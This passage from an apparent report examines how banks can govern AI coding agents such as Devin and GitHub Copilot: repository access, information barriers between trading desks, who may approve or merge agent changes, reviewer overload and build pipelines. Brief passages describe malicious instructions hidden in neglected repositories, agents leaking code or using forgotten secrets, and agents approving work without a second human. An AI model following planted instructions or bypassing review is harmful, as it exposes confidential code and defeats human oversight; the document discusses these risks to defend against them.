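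Who may direct an agent should probably depend on what the program does. A program that formats a weekly report does little harm if it fails, so a banker can reasonably build it on a platform. A program that influences prices, trades or payments needs an engineer, however good the platform is. Neither Goldman nor BNY has published the data on errors, costs or savings needed to compare their policies fairly.

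### Handing a prototype to an engineer

The arrangement that Argenti praised in July, in which a trader builds a prototype and an engineer improves it, could combine the trader's knowledge of what the screen should show with the engineer's knowledge of how to make it reliable. It only works if responsibility actually passes to the engineer along with the prototype. A Forbes essay that SoylentNews reposted describes a marketing manager whose prototype reaches customers within a week because nobody asked who had decided to release it. The story may be simplified, but a trading desk could come to depend on a prototype in the same way.

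The prototype should have two named owners before anyone improves it, since the trader can't repair the program and the engineer can't decide which clients matter. In MUFG's compliance office, staff likewise decide what to build and why, while engineers and outside partners handle the design, technical work and quality checks. When a rule changes, the engineers can update the system to meet the requirements the compliance staff set.

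The code then has to move from the trader's computer to one of the bank's repositories. The engineer should first remove any passwords or client data that the trader or the agent left in the files. The program may also have been reading market data through the trader's login. It needs its own service account, with access only to what the screen requires.

The next step is to write tests, which requires the trader's knowledge. For the screen that tracks falling client activity, the trader could supply a dozen past cases with known answers. These might include a client that cancelled most of its orders, which should trigger an alert, and a client that stopped trading because of a public holiday, which should not. The engineer can add tests for problems the trader is unlikely to think of, such as a data feed that stops halfway through the morning.

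Finally, another engineer should review the program as if it were new, because one trader's successful use of it for a month is little evidence of how it will behave for a whole desk. The reviewer may decide to discard the code and keep the prototype as a description of what to build. The prototype can still be worthwhile if it shows early on what users want changed. Staff in MUFG's compliance office found that a system could meet every written requirement and still not work the way they wanted.

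All this takes engineers' time. If vibe coding lets traders produce prototypes in hours, a bank can soon have more than its engineers can examine, and someone has to choose which to drop. Goldman's new rule reduces the number of prototypes. Traders there can still describe an idea in writing or work with a strat, who can build the prototype with an agent and is better able than the trader to notice errors in the code.

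## Which repositories can an agent read and change?

A coding agent can work with any repository an administrator has opened to it, which may include some that the person assigning the task isn't allowed to see. Cognition and GitHub often change how their agents get access, so a bank should check the current documentation before relying on any limit that applied in 2026.

### How an administrator gives Devin access

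Companies usually keep their repositories on GitHub in one or more organisations, which are shared accounts with their own members and administrators. According to Cognition's GitHub guide, only an administrator can connect Devin to an organisation. The administrator picks either "All repositories" or "Select repositories", and Devin can then read the chosen repositories, push branches to them and open pull requests. The administrator can change the choice later in GitHub's settings.

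Large customers get a second layer of control because an enterprise can set up several Devin organisations, each a group of people with its own repositories and settings. Cognition's *Git Integrations* explains that a Devin organisation starts with no repositories. An enterprise administrator then grants it access to all the repositories in a GitHub organisation or to individual ones. A bank could connect 400 repositories to Devin but let the payments team's Devin organisation use only 12 of them.

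Every member of a Devin organisation can use all of its repositories, so the bank has to choose the members and the repositories together. Cognition's *Understanding Organizations* recommends one Devin organisation for each GitHub team, and its examples include a team for payment processing and billing.

For companies that run GitHub's software on their own servers, Cognition documents another method. The company creates a service account for Devin and issues a token that works only for selected private repositories. Devin loses all access to GitHub when the token expires, which could interrupt a task but also ends access that everybody has forgotten about.

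### Whose permissions Devin uses

Devin uses the permissions that the organisation granted it, not those of the person running the session, according to Cognition's guide for companies with their own servers and the general GitHub guide. Two engineers in the same Devin organisation therefore get an agent with the same access, even if one of them can open only a handful of repositories on GitHub.

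An engineer can link a personal GitHub account to Devin. If an administrator has chosen the required setting, pull requests from that engineer's sessions then appear under the engineer's name. Cognition presents this as a change in attribution, which matters for merge rights, not as a limit on what the agent can read.

Cognition's release notes describe a newer feature, "GitHub Team Sync", that complicates the rule by copying access from GitHub into Devin. Where a company uses it, GitHub teams and roles determine who may use which repository. Devin prompts blocked users to link their GitHub account or request access on GitHub. The feature existed by November 6, 2026, when Cognition's *2026* (2026), a later set of release notes, compared a new sync for another code-hosting system with the existing ones for GitHub and GitLab.

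Both descriptions could be correct. Team Sync may control which repositories a person can select, while the agent still connects to GitHub with the organisation's permissions. Cognition's notes don't make clear whether a running session could then open a repository that its user could not have selected. A bank can test this by having a developer ask the agent to open a harmless repository that the developer can't access.

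### Counting the extra exposure

Suppose a bank's GitHub organisation has 400 repositories, and one developer may read 60 of them. If the administrator installs the agent on all 400 and does not narrow its access further, the agent can read 340 repositories that the developer can't open on GitHub, and the developer could ask it to explain the code in them. If the developer's Devin organisation has only the same 60 repositories, the agent doesn't expose any others to the developer.

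They do have to be the same 60. If the Devin organisation has 60 repositories but the developer may read only 45 of them, the developer may not read the other 15.

Groups of developers make this harder. Suppose two developers may each read 60 repositories and share 40 of them. A Devin organisation containing all 80 repositories would expose to each developer 20 that they may not read. To prevent this, the bank would have to limit the organisation to the 40 shared repositories, and each developer would need another organisation for their other 20. Cognition's advice to match organisations to existing teams helps because people on the same team tend to have similar access. Team Sync, if Devin enforces it throughout a session, would solve the problem by limiting each person to A ∩ U, the repositories that both the agent and the person may read.

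The difference is small if the bank already lets its engineers read most repositories. If every engineer may read 395 of the 400, an agent installed on all 400 exposes only five more. But those five are probably the ones the bank most wants to protect, so it should check which repositories make up the difference as well as how many.

### An information barrier between two trading desks

Suppose one trading desk carries out large orders for clients, and another quotes prices at which the bank itself will buy and sell. The second desk could trade ahead of the clients' orders if it knew about them, so an information barrier keeps it from finding out. The first desk's code could reveal some of this information. If its program splits every large order into equal parts and sends one every four minutes, anyone who has read the code could recognise the pattern in the market. The test files might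 also contain real orders that somebody copied years ago.

Suppose the first desk has 25 repositories of its own, the second has 30, and both use another 15. A single Devin organisation with all 70 would give the first desk's developers access to 30 repositories they shouldn't see, and the second desk's developers access to 25. Two Devin organisations, one with the first desk's 40 repositories and one with the second desk's 45, would each include the shared 15 and give neither group access to repositories it shouldn't see.

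Putting the desks in separate Devin organisations doesn't complete the barrier between them. A session record can quote code the agent read, and administrators can make new sessions visible across a company's whole Devin account by default, according to Cognition's note of November 6, 2026. Administrators can also restrict sharing to the session's own organisation, which these desks would need. Anyone who belongs to both organisations can see both sides of the barrier, so the bank would have to keep the number of such people small.

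Information can also cross the barrier between the two desks through shared repositories. An agent working for the first desk might put that desk's order-splitting code into a shared library, where the second desk's developers could read it. Engineers are supposed to put reusable code in libraries, so the agent would be following good programming practice. A reviewer who knows about the barrier would have to notice the problem.

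A mislabelled repository can also undermine the barrier. On GitHub, an "internal" repository is open to people throughout the company, while a "private" one is open only to those with specific permission. Cognition's sync for companies with their own servers follows the same rule, so members of one GitHub organisation can read internal repositories in its sister organisations. A desk that marked its trading code internal by mistake would already be exposing it, and an agent would make the code easier to find.

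### One repository at a time

GitHub's cloud agent changes only one repository per task and normally reads only that one. Anyone allowed to give it tasks there has write access, so they can already read all of the code. In the example with 400 repositories, the agent therefore can't read any repository that the user can't (A \ U is empty), and an administrator doesn't have to select repositories to ensure this.

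The agent is off by default for business customers, but once an administrator turns it on, people can use it in every repository except those opted out, according to GitHub's guide to managing access. A bank with 400 repositories could have the agent on in all of them, while each session reads only one.

A bank can loosen the limit on reading. GitHub writes in its application card that the cloud agent cannot access other repositories, but according to its overview, customers can configure broader access through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools and data. The agent's default connection uses a token that can only read the current repository, and customers can replace that token with a more powerful one. The new token would presumably give the same access whoever started the task, so it could bring back the extra exposure that the default prevents.

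Administrators can use Copilot's content exclusions setting to tell it to ignore certain files, but GitHub acknowledges that the cloud agent can still read and change them. A bank that wanted to hide one pricing formula from the agent would have to move it to a repository where the agent is turned off.

### Wide or narrow access

The main argument for wide access is that software changes often affect several repositories. Suppose a payments service starts sending dates in a new format. The fraud checker and the accounting system that read its messages are in other repositories. An agent with access only to the payments service could update it, pass its tests and break the other two. With access to all three, it could find the code that depends on the old format and prepare matching changes. A developer using GitHub's cloud agent would have to start three tasks, one for each repository, and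 keep the changes consistent.

Cognition, which benefits commercially when customers use Devin in more places, generally favours wide access. Its setup guide for enterprises compares Devin to a new engineer, who needs the same services and tools as the rest of the team. Its guide for companies with their own servers recommends granting Devin access to all repositories at installation. The enterprise can still limit each Devin organisation to a few of them, and administrators don't have to return to GitHub for every new project. But if someone grants a Devin organisation the wrong repositories, the installation settings won't block that access.

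Security searches are a better reason to connect many repositories. An agent with access to 60 repositories will miss any program outside them that uses a flawed library. On November 2, 2026, Cognition raised the limit for one code scan from 500 repositories to 1,000.

The obvious argument for narrow access is confidentiality. GitHub warns that its cloud agent could leak code and other sensitive information, by accident or because of malicious input, so it restricts the agent's internet access. If that restriction fails, an agent with access to fewer repositories can leak less.

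A repository's history can also contain forgotten secrets. If somebody saved a database password in 2015 and deleted it the next day, the password is still in the history unless somebody removed it there too. People rarely look through commits that old, but an agent might do so while working out why a line of code exists. If the password still works, the agent may be able to open the database. A bank should therefore search a repository's history for secrets, and replace any it finds, before connecting an agent.

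Wide access also makes a single error more damaging. If a developer wrongly tells an agent with access to 400 repositories that nobody uses a certain setting, the agent can propose the same bad change in all of them, and a reviewer who has approved 50 identical changes may not read the next one carefully. Wide access can also expose well-guarded repositories to attacks through neglected ones. Somebody could hide a malicious instruction in the files of an old internal tool, and an agent that followed it might also have access to the trading code.

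Narrow access is probably the better default for a bank, with wide searches as an exception. A central security team that is already allowed to read all 400 repositories could run an agent across them without exposing anything new to its members. The security team could then give each team a list of programs to fix, and that team's agent would need access only to the team's own repositories.

Cognition also offers a "DeepWiki Only" role. A person with this role can use only DeepWiki, which contains documentation that Devin writes automatically for repositories, and Ask Devin, which answers questions about code. The role is useful for someone who needs to understand a program but shouldn't change it. However, a clear explanation of how a trading program sets its prices may be more useful to a rival than the code itself.

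### An illustrative tiered scheme

A bank could sort its repositories by the harm an agent could do with them. For repositories in general, GitHub's *Best practices for organizing work in your enterprise* suggests grouping those that need the same policies or access restrictions, such as highly confidential work. GitHub also advises companies to decide, before turning on its cloud agent, which organisations and repositories will have it. No bank or industry body appears to have published a tiered scheme for coding agents, so the one in this table is an illustration.

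| Tier | Examples | What the agent may read | What the agent may change | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Internal tools | Room booking, staff directory | Every repository in the tier | Every repository in the tier | Vendor's shared cloud |
| 2. Ordinary customer software | Branch finder, help pages | The team's own repositories | The team's own repositories | Vendor's shared cloud |
| 3. Customer data and shared code | Customer records, login, common libraries | Named repositories, after a search for old secrets | One repository per task | Environment reserved for the bank |
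| 4. Payment and trading engines | Payment messages, pricing, release scripts | Nothing by default; one named repository for an approved task | That repository, until the task ends | Machines in the bank's own account, or no agent |

The scheme assumes the agent proposes every change through a pull request. It also allows agents some access to the top tier, because payment and trading programs need security patches too.

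Letting an agent read a repository can carry quite different risks from letting it change one. A program that formats payment messages to a public standard may contain few secrets, but a bad change could send a payment twice. A research program that tests trading ideas can't move money, but its code may be among the most valuable the bank has. Each repository should go in the tier that fits the greater of its two risks, from reading or from changes.

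Some repositories look less important than they are. Release scripts are often short, but an agent that changes them could affect every program the bank releases. A small date-handling library belongs in the top tier if the payment engine uses it. The bank therefore needs to know which programs depend on each repository and to check again when those dependencies change.

New repositories need a tier too, and Cognition's documentation is inconsistent about whether Devin can create them. Cognition's GitHub guide says it can if the customer grants the permission, while the guide for companies with their own servers says it can't. But Cognition's release notes of October 14, 2026 list repository creation among the permissions that new installations on those servers request. A bank can avoid this uncertainty by refusing the permission and having a person create each repository.

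An administrator can stop a Devin organisation from using a repository by removing the grant in Devin's settings, but records of earlier sessions may still quote the code. In October 2026, Cognition cut the period in which people can resume a sleeping session from 30 days to 14, but the session's history remains available after those 14 days. A bank that removes a trading repository because someone connected it by mistake should also check who can read the sessions that used it.

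### The vendor's cloud or the bank's own

Hosting determines which outside companies handle the bank's code. Cognition divides Devin into a "brain", which works out what to do, and a "Devbox", the machine where it does the work. Cognition's *Enterprise Deployment* describes the agent's workspace as having a command line, a browser and a code editor. When Devin works on a repository, the code has to be on the Devbox, and the brain has to receive at least the parts it reasons about.

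In the option called Enterprise Cloud, both parts run in a cloud that Cognition's customers share. Cognition encrypts the data and gives every session its own isolated machine, so one customer's code should not end up in another's session. The second option, Customer Dedicated Deployment, gives the customer an environment that no other customer uses, with a private connection to its own network. This better protects a bank against a failure to keep customers apart. But Cognition still hosts the environment, though the name could suggest otherwise, so the bank has to trust Cognition's staff and security.

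A third arrangement, Devin Outposts, is closer to running the agent in the bank's own cloud. Cloudflare, which rents out computing services, explains how Devin enterprise customers can set up the machines for their sessions in their own Cloudflare accounts. The bank would then control the account that holds the working copy of the code, although Cloudflare would own the computers. The instructions cover the machines but not the brain, so parts of the code would presumably still go to Cognition whenever Devin had to decide what to do next.

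A bank can also run the harness itself and reach an AI model through its own account with a cloud provider, as MUFG's main bank has prepared to do with Claude Code. The model still receives code, but the bank may be able to keep that code with a cloud company it already uses for other confidential data. However, the bank has to maintain more of the system. A machine inside its network may be able to reach internal systems that a machine in the vendor's cloud can't, so the bank must restrict its connections.

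Where a bank hosts an agent does not affect which repositories the agent exposes to the bank's own staff. If the bank runs the agent on its own machines and gives it all 400 repositories, the developer who may read 60 still gains access to the other 340. If the agent runs in Cognition's shared cloud with only those 60 repositories, the developer sees nothing new, but code from the 60 leaves the bank. Even the most private hosting would leave the information barrier between the two trading desks open if both desks used the same Devin organisation.

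## Can an agent open, approve or merge its own changes?

Coding agents can usually open pull requests, but whether they can approve or merge them depends on the product and the bank's settings. GitHub's cloud agent can't approve or merge them. Devin can merge if the repository's rules allow it, and Cognition is testing a feature that lets Devin approve them too. With either product, if the repository is loosely configured, the person who asked for a change can be its only reviewer. That defeats two-person review, the rule that whoever makes a change can't be the only one to approve it.

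### The five rights

A bank that connects an agent to a repository has to decide whether the agent may push a branch, open a pull request, approve it, merge it, or change the rules for merging. An ordinary programmer's account often allows all of these except changing the rules.

According to GitHub, its cloud agent can normally push to only one branch, which it creates, but if someone mentions the agent on an existing pull request, it can push to that pull request's branch instead. Microsoft's training page *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* still describes the agent as unable to modify a pull request it didn't create, but that description is probably out of date. Cognition describes Devin as working in repositories like a regular contributor and mentions no one-branch limit, so a bank that wants to keep Devin off certain branches should protect those branches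 itself.

Both agents can open pull requests. GitHub's agent opens them as drafts, and a person has to mark a draft as ready for review before anyone can merge it. If someone with write access comments "/devin" and an instruction on an open pull request, Devin starts a session and may take over the pull request.

GitHub's agent can't approve any pull request. Devin can if the bank has access to Autoapprover, a feature in testing that is described in Cognition's *Devin Review*. Autoapprover judges whether a change matches its author's stated intent, whether it keeps the code maintainable, and whether it could cause a reliability or security incident. It then approves the pull request or leaves it for a person.

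The products also differ on merging. GitHub requires a person to merge its agent's work. Cognition advises customers to protect the main branch so that all required checks pass "before Devin can merge changes", and gives similar advice to companies that run GitHub on their own servers. This implies that Devin can merge into an unprotected branch. Required checks are usually automated tests, so a bank that required only those could let Devin merge a change that no person had read. The same risk exists on Bitbucket, a rival to GitHub, where write permission is enough to merge a pull request unless the customer restricts merging to particular people, according to Atlassian's *Merge a pull request*.

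A person can turn on auto-merge for a change in advance, and GitHub then merges it once it meets the repository's conditions. GitHub's *Managing auto-merge for pull requests in your repository* gives required reviews and required tests as examples. If only an approval is missing, approving the change also triggers the merge. Autoapprover never merges changes itself, but Cognition warns that its approval can trigger an auto-merge.

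The right to change the rules is the easiest to refuse, because ordinary programming tasks don't need it. On GitHub, administrators have this right, so the bank should not make an agent's account an administrator. However, companies keep some rules in ordinary files, which an agent can propose changes to. Cognition's Autoapprover reads a repository's approval policy from the branch that will receive the change, so a pull request can't supply its own policy, and any pull request that edits the policy needs a human reviewer. A bank should protect its other rule files in the same way.

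### Who counts as the author

GitHub doesn't let the author of a pull request approve it. This rule worked well when the author was the person who had decided what to change. With an agent, the recorded author may be the agent's account, and the person who gave it the task may then be able to approve the pull request.

According to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), Copilot and Devin have their own accounts, while pull requests from Codex, Cursor or Claude Code appear under the name of whoever started the agent. Cognition's "Open PRs as" setting lets administrators choose the author of Devin's pull requests. With "Devin", the agent is always the author. With "User", the author is the person whose session it is if they have linked a GitHub account, and Devin if they haven't. With "User only", the pull request fails to open if there is no linked account.

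Suppose an engineer, Ana, asks an agent for a change in a repository that requires one approval. Her colleague Tom can review it, both have write access, and no AI system approves changes. The table shows who could give the required approval. GitHub documents the Copilot result. The other rows are inferences from GitHub's rule about authors and from how each tool opens pull requests.

| How the pull request opens | Recorded author | Who could be the only approver |
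|---|---|---|
| Copilot cloud agent | Copilot | Tom |
| Devin, set to "Devin" | Devin | Ana or Tom |
| Devin, set to "User", Ana's account linked | Ana | Tom |
| Devin, set to "User", Ana's account not linked | Devin | Ana or Tom |
| Devin, set to "User only", Ana's account not linked | None, because the attempt fails | Nobody |
| Claude Code on Ana's computer | Ana | Tom |

When Devin is the recorded author, Ana could therefore ask for a change, approve it alone and merge it without Tom seeing it. Cognition's GitHub guide doesn't mention a rule against this. It would probably be a problem for a bank in the EU, which requires approvers to be independent of requesters.

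According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the requester's approval of a pull request from Copilot, GitHub's own agent, doesn't count towards the required number of approvals. If the repository requires approvals, another reviewer therefore has to approve it. If it requires none, Ana could presumably mark the draft as ready and merge it herself. That would meet GitHub's promise that a person reviews the agent's work, but the only reviewer would be the person who requested it.

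Two other Devin settings can affect who may approve a pull request. One lets Devin open the pull request in the name of anyone who contributed to the session, not just the person who started it. If Ana directed the work for two hours and Tom added one comment, the pull request could appear under Tom's name, and Ana could approve it. The other setting applies to tasks that start automatically. Their pull requests open as Devin even under "User only", so an engineer who scheduled a weekly upgrade might be able to approve every one of them. GitHub attributes such pull requests to the person who set up the automation and doesn't let that person approve them.

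On companies' own servers, some older links between accounts stop working when a token expires, and pull requests that should open under a person's name open as Devin instead. A bank that relied on the "User" setting might not notice that some of its engineers could again approve their own requests.

Turning on Autoapprover creates the opposite problem. GitHub doesn't let Devin approve its own pull requests, so Cognition tells customers to have Devin open them under the user's name. Ana is then the recorded author and can't approve the change, but Devin can. If the repository requires one approval, Devin could write and approve the change without Tom having to review it. The "User" setting therefore supports two-person review only when Devin isn't also approving changes.

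### Rules that restore two-person review

A bank can close most of these gaps with branch protection. It should first require approvals, because GitHub's restriction on Copilot requesters has no effect without that requirement. One required approval is enough for Copilot's changes, provided no AI system can give it. For Devin's changes, that approval could come from Ana or from Devin itself, depending on the settings.

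Requiring two approvals would solve this for Devin. If Devin is the author, it can't approve, so two people have to, at least one of them not Ana. If Ana is the author, Devin can supply only one approval, so another person has to supply the second. This fails if the bank also uses another company's automatic approver, because that approver and Ana could supply both approvals on a change Devin wrote. Requiring two approvals also roughly doubles the reviewing that people do on some changes.

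Naming code owners often takes less effort. A code owner is a person or team responsible for particular files, and a repository can require an owner's approval for any change to them. Cognition says that Autoapprover's approval does not count as a code owner's. However, if Ana is an owner and Devin is the author, Ana can approve as an owner. A bank can prevent this by combining required owner approval with the "User only" setting. Ana then becomes the author, so another owner has to approve. The list of owners should also have an owner, so that nobody can change it without review.

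A bank should also cancel existing approvals whenever new commits are pushed, so that the reviewer has to look at the change again. Devin answers comments on its pull requests automatically while its session remains open. Suppose Tom approves a change but suggests a clearer name for one function in a comment. Devin renames the function and also changes how the function rounds a payment. If Tom's approval still stands, Ana can merge code that he hasn't seen.

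But if Tom, as the reviewer, mentions Copilot on Ana's pull request and tells it to make a change, he may end up approving something he asked for himself. GitHub's restriction covers the person who asked the agent to create the pull request. That was Ana, so it isn't clear whether the restriction would stop Tom from approving the addition. This hardly matters for a small correction, because Ana can check it before merging. If Tom has had the agent rewrite half the change, someone else should review it.

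The bank should not exempt service accounts from these rules. Companies often make exceptions so that automated releases don't have to wait for a person. If Devin used an exempt account, it could merge without the approvals described above. GitHub's cloud agent is subject to a repository's branch protections, but a bank should still check the list of exceptions, particularly if several programs share one account.

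An agent on an engineer's computer is harder to restrict, because branch protection can't distinguish it from the engineer. If Claude Code can use Ana's GitHub login, it may be able to approve Tom's pull requests in her name. Each approval would count as a second person's review even if Ana had never opened the pull request. The bank can reduce this risk by giving the agent a token that can push branches but can't submit reviews or merge.

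### Whether reviewers can keep up

Two-person review helps only if the second person reads the code, and agents give that person much more to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineering output, measured in merged pull requests per engineer, within a year. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and logs of when each developer used Cursor or Claude Code.

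The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. AI probably did not cause the whole increase. When He and colleagues compared developers with others in the same month, their main estimate of AI's effect was a 1.46-fold increase. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

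The reason for the increase makes little difference to reviewers. A bank team that reviews 100 pull requests a week at 20 minutes each needs about 33 hours. At 2.09 times the volume, it needs about 70 hours, and if it still has only 33, each pull request gets less than ten minutes. Review time could rise further because the median pull request at the company grew from 35 changed lines to 61. The number of developers submitting changes also rose, so total volume reached 3.1 times its earlier level, which would require 103 hours of review from the same team.

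The company did not find all that time. The number of people reviewing code grew only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of all pull requests on which human reviewers left a written comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while approvals without comment stayed at about half. A careful reviewer may have nothing to say about a good change, but that is unlikely to explain so large a shift.

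Despite this, quality did not obviously collapse. The share of pull requests that people merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues regard as essentially flat. The share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next week or two.

These results are reassuring about sudden failures but less informative about the errors that worry a bank most. Engineers reverse a change only after somebody notices a problem, and a program that calculates interest one cent too low on a rare type of account could run for months without a complaint. The number of reversals also grew, but the reversal share looks better because the number of pull requests grew faster. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, outages and code that becomes harder to maintain.

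The company was also unusually well suited to AI, with no spending limits on the tools and many new repositories. Adopting AI raised a developer's output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022, but the estimated increase in older ones was 12% and not statistically significant. Banks have a lot of old software, so their reviewers may face a smaller increase, at least until agents get better at working with it.

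Other research also finds that human review is uneven. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. Among a group the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, though it fell only to about 40% in repositories that were active throughout. A bank could therefore have a high average review rate while few of the changes from its heaviest users of agents are reviewed.

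The people who most need a careful reviewer may not get one. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. Those from contributors with little ownership of the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. The equivalent in a bank would be a new employee whose agent writes tidy code for a program the employee doesn't yet understand. Required approval would at least force someone to open the pull request.

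### How often people accept agents' changes

The largest body of evidence on what reviewers do with agents' work comes from open-source software. In *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) introduced AIDev, a dataset of 456,535 pull requests that five agents had produced in 61,453 repositories by June 2025. They compared agents with humans only in popular repositories, which left 7,122 pull requests by agents and 6,628 by humans. A later release, described in *AIDev* (2026), has 932,791 agent pull requests.

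People's pull requests were accepted more often than those of any of the five agents. Some pull requests were still open when Li and colleagues collected the data, which lowers the acceptance rates. About 30% of Copilot's were neither accepted nor rejected. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) used a later version of AIDev and counted only closed pull requests that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on. The table shows the results of both studies and the median time to acceptance from Li and colleagues' study.

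| Author | Accepted, Li and colleagues | Median time to acceptance | Accepted among closed and reviewed, *Comparing AI Coding Agents* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 76.8% | 3.9 hours | Not compared |
| OpenAI Codex | 65.3% | 0.3 hours | 77.9% |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 6.9 hours | 71.9% |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 2.4 hours | 74.5% |
| Devin | 48.9% | 2.2 hours | 61.6% |
| GitHub Copilot | 38.2% | 17.2 hours | 68.0% |

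The ranking of the agents is weak evidence of which one a bank should buy, because developers may give different agents different work and all five have changed a great deal since mid-2025. Acceptance also means something different inside a bank, where the engineer has usually asked the agent for the change and wants to use it. Open-source maintainers often receive changes that nobody on the project requested.

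The 18-minute median for Codex is harder to interpret, because speed alone is a poor measure of how carefully people review. Reviewers may have recognised simple changes as correct, or they may barely have looked. Li and colleagues found that 58.2% of agents' pull requests had no explicit review, compared with 75.3% of humans'. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's, but that four of the five agents drew more comments. In He and colleagues' company, by contrast, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review began.

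METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tested acceptance more directly in *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It recruited four maintainers of three well-known open-source projects to review 296 pull requests by AI systems. The pull requests came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents try to fix real reported problems and automated tests check the results. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each pull request.

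The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and would have merged 68% of them. To account for this disagreement among reviewers, METR treated 68% as a perfect score. A model would therefore score 50% if the maintainers accepted 34% of its changes. On this scale, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

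Some of the rejections were about style or a project's conventions, but others were more serious because the change didn't solve the reported problem or broke other code. Passing the tests therefore didn't show that a change was ready to merge, which is a strong argument against a bank letting an agent merge whenever its tests pass.

But the study probably overstates how often today's agents would fail. The newest model it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025. The agents had one attempt, whereas a programmer normally gets to respond to a reviewer's comments. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. On the other hand, it told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made the agents' changes easier to accept.

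Cognition's later benchmark, FrontierCode, also measures whether a maintainer would merge an agent's work. According to Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), the best model in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the hardest set of tasks. Stronger models have appeared since, and a library upgrade is usually much easier than those tasks. The low score is still notable because Cognition sells a coding agent and has an incentive to make agents look good.

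### Merging low-risk changes automatically

The best argument for merging some changes without a human reviewer is that reviewers have limited time. If a team must approve 200 pull requests a week and 80 of them correct spelling in help pages, reviewers have less attention for more important changes. If they routinely approve changes without reading them, the approval record is also misleading, because it includes changes that nobody checked. Waiting for a reviewer also delays security patches.

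The company studied by He and colleagues did something similar late in the study, when it began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. The share of changes that engineers reversed did not rise, but slow-moving problems had little time to appear.

It is hard to tell which changes are low-risk. An automatic approver would probably have classed the payments upgrade described earlier as safe, because it matched its author's stated intent and passed every test. A human reviewer could easily have missed the danger too, but someone who knew the payment network might have asked what would happen if it responded slowly.

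Automatic reviewers may miss the same errors as the agent that wrote the code. Li and colleagues found that Copilot's own review bot produced 91% of the automated reviews on Copilot's pull requests. By default, GitHub's agent also has Copilot's reviewer check its work before it finishes. This check can catch careless errors, but it adds little if both systems are wrong about how a payment network behaves.

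Automated reviewers don't necessarily approve whatever bots write. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that bot-written pull requests that Copilot had reviewed merged at a rate 21.5% lower than those without a Copilot review. People still made decisions about those changes, so the result doesn't show what would happen if the AI's approval were enough to merge a change.

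Even the companies that sell automatic approval recommend caution. Greptile's *Auto-approve PRs* advises customers to use the feature only for low-risk changes, and the default settings require a perfect score from Greptile's own review. Cognition suggests starting Autoapprover on a narrow set of pull requests and inspecting its decisions before adding more. It also warns that written instructions guide Autoapprover's judgement but aren't exact rules. A bank that never wants it to approve changes to payment code should therefore exclude those files in the settings rather than rely only on a written instruction.

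Low risk is easier to define by what a change can affect than by how simple it looks. A bank could allow automatic merging for a repository that contains only help pages, since no program depends on them. Agents also did best on documentation in Li and colleagues' data, where maintainers accepted 88.6% of Codex's documentation changes, compared with 76.5% of people's. But some documentation still needs a reviewer. If engineers follow a written guide to restart the payments service during an outage, a wrong command in that guide could make the outage worse.

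For code that runs, a bank should probably keep mandatory human review and save reviewers' time in other ways. It could limit how many pull requests each team's agents may have open at once, or ask for smaller changes. For 50 identical upgrades, one engineer could examine the first in depth, including what changed inside the library, and a script could confirm that the other 49 contain the same edit. A person would still approve each one, but could focus on how that program uses the library.

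Citi said in 2025 that it combined automated testing with human review, which is close to this. Griffiths didn't say whether the reviewer could be the developer who had given Devin the task, so his account doesn't show that Citi required two people. No bank appears to have published a more precise rule on who may approve or merge an agent's changes.

A bank that wants to relax mandatory review can first run Autoapprover in what Cognition calls shadow mode, where it posts its verdicts as comments and approves nothing. After a few months, the bank could compare those verdicts with its reviewers' decisions. Agreement would be weak evidence if the reviewers had been approving nearly everything. A better test would be to put known faults, such as a payment that goes out twice when the network is slow, into some pull requests in a practice repository and count how many the reviewers and Autoapprover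 each find.

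## What can an agent run and reach in build pipelines and test environments?

A coding agent can normally run almost any program on a temporary machine set up for its task. The bank's pipeline may then run the agent's changes again, often with access to systems the agent can't reach. GitHub makes that second run wait for a person's approval unless an administrator turns the wait off. Copilot and Devin differ in how they handle internet access and secrets, and a bank can restrict both.

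An agent has to run code because reading it isn't enough to show that a change works. In the payments upgrade, the new library may have renamed a function that the service uses in six places. If the agent updates only five, running the program will probably reveal the sixth. Cognition compares an agent without a working environment to a developer without a laptop, because the agent can't build the project, run the tests or verify its own work.

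Coding agents are hard to restrict because, as NVIDIA points out in its security advice on agents, they run arbitrary code by design. A list of permitted commands gives limited protection, because a permitted command may run a program that the agent has just written. That program can do anything the machine allows, so what the machine can reach matters more than which commands the agent may type.

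### Why a pipeline can do more than the agent

GitHub gives its cloud agent only the secrets added to a special environment for Copilot, not those that a repository or organisation stores for its pipelines. The pipeline for the payments service might have a key to the test payment network, a token for publishing finished packages, and permission to write to the repository to record version numbers. Some pipelines can also start a release.

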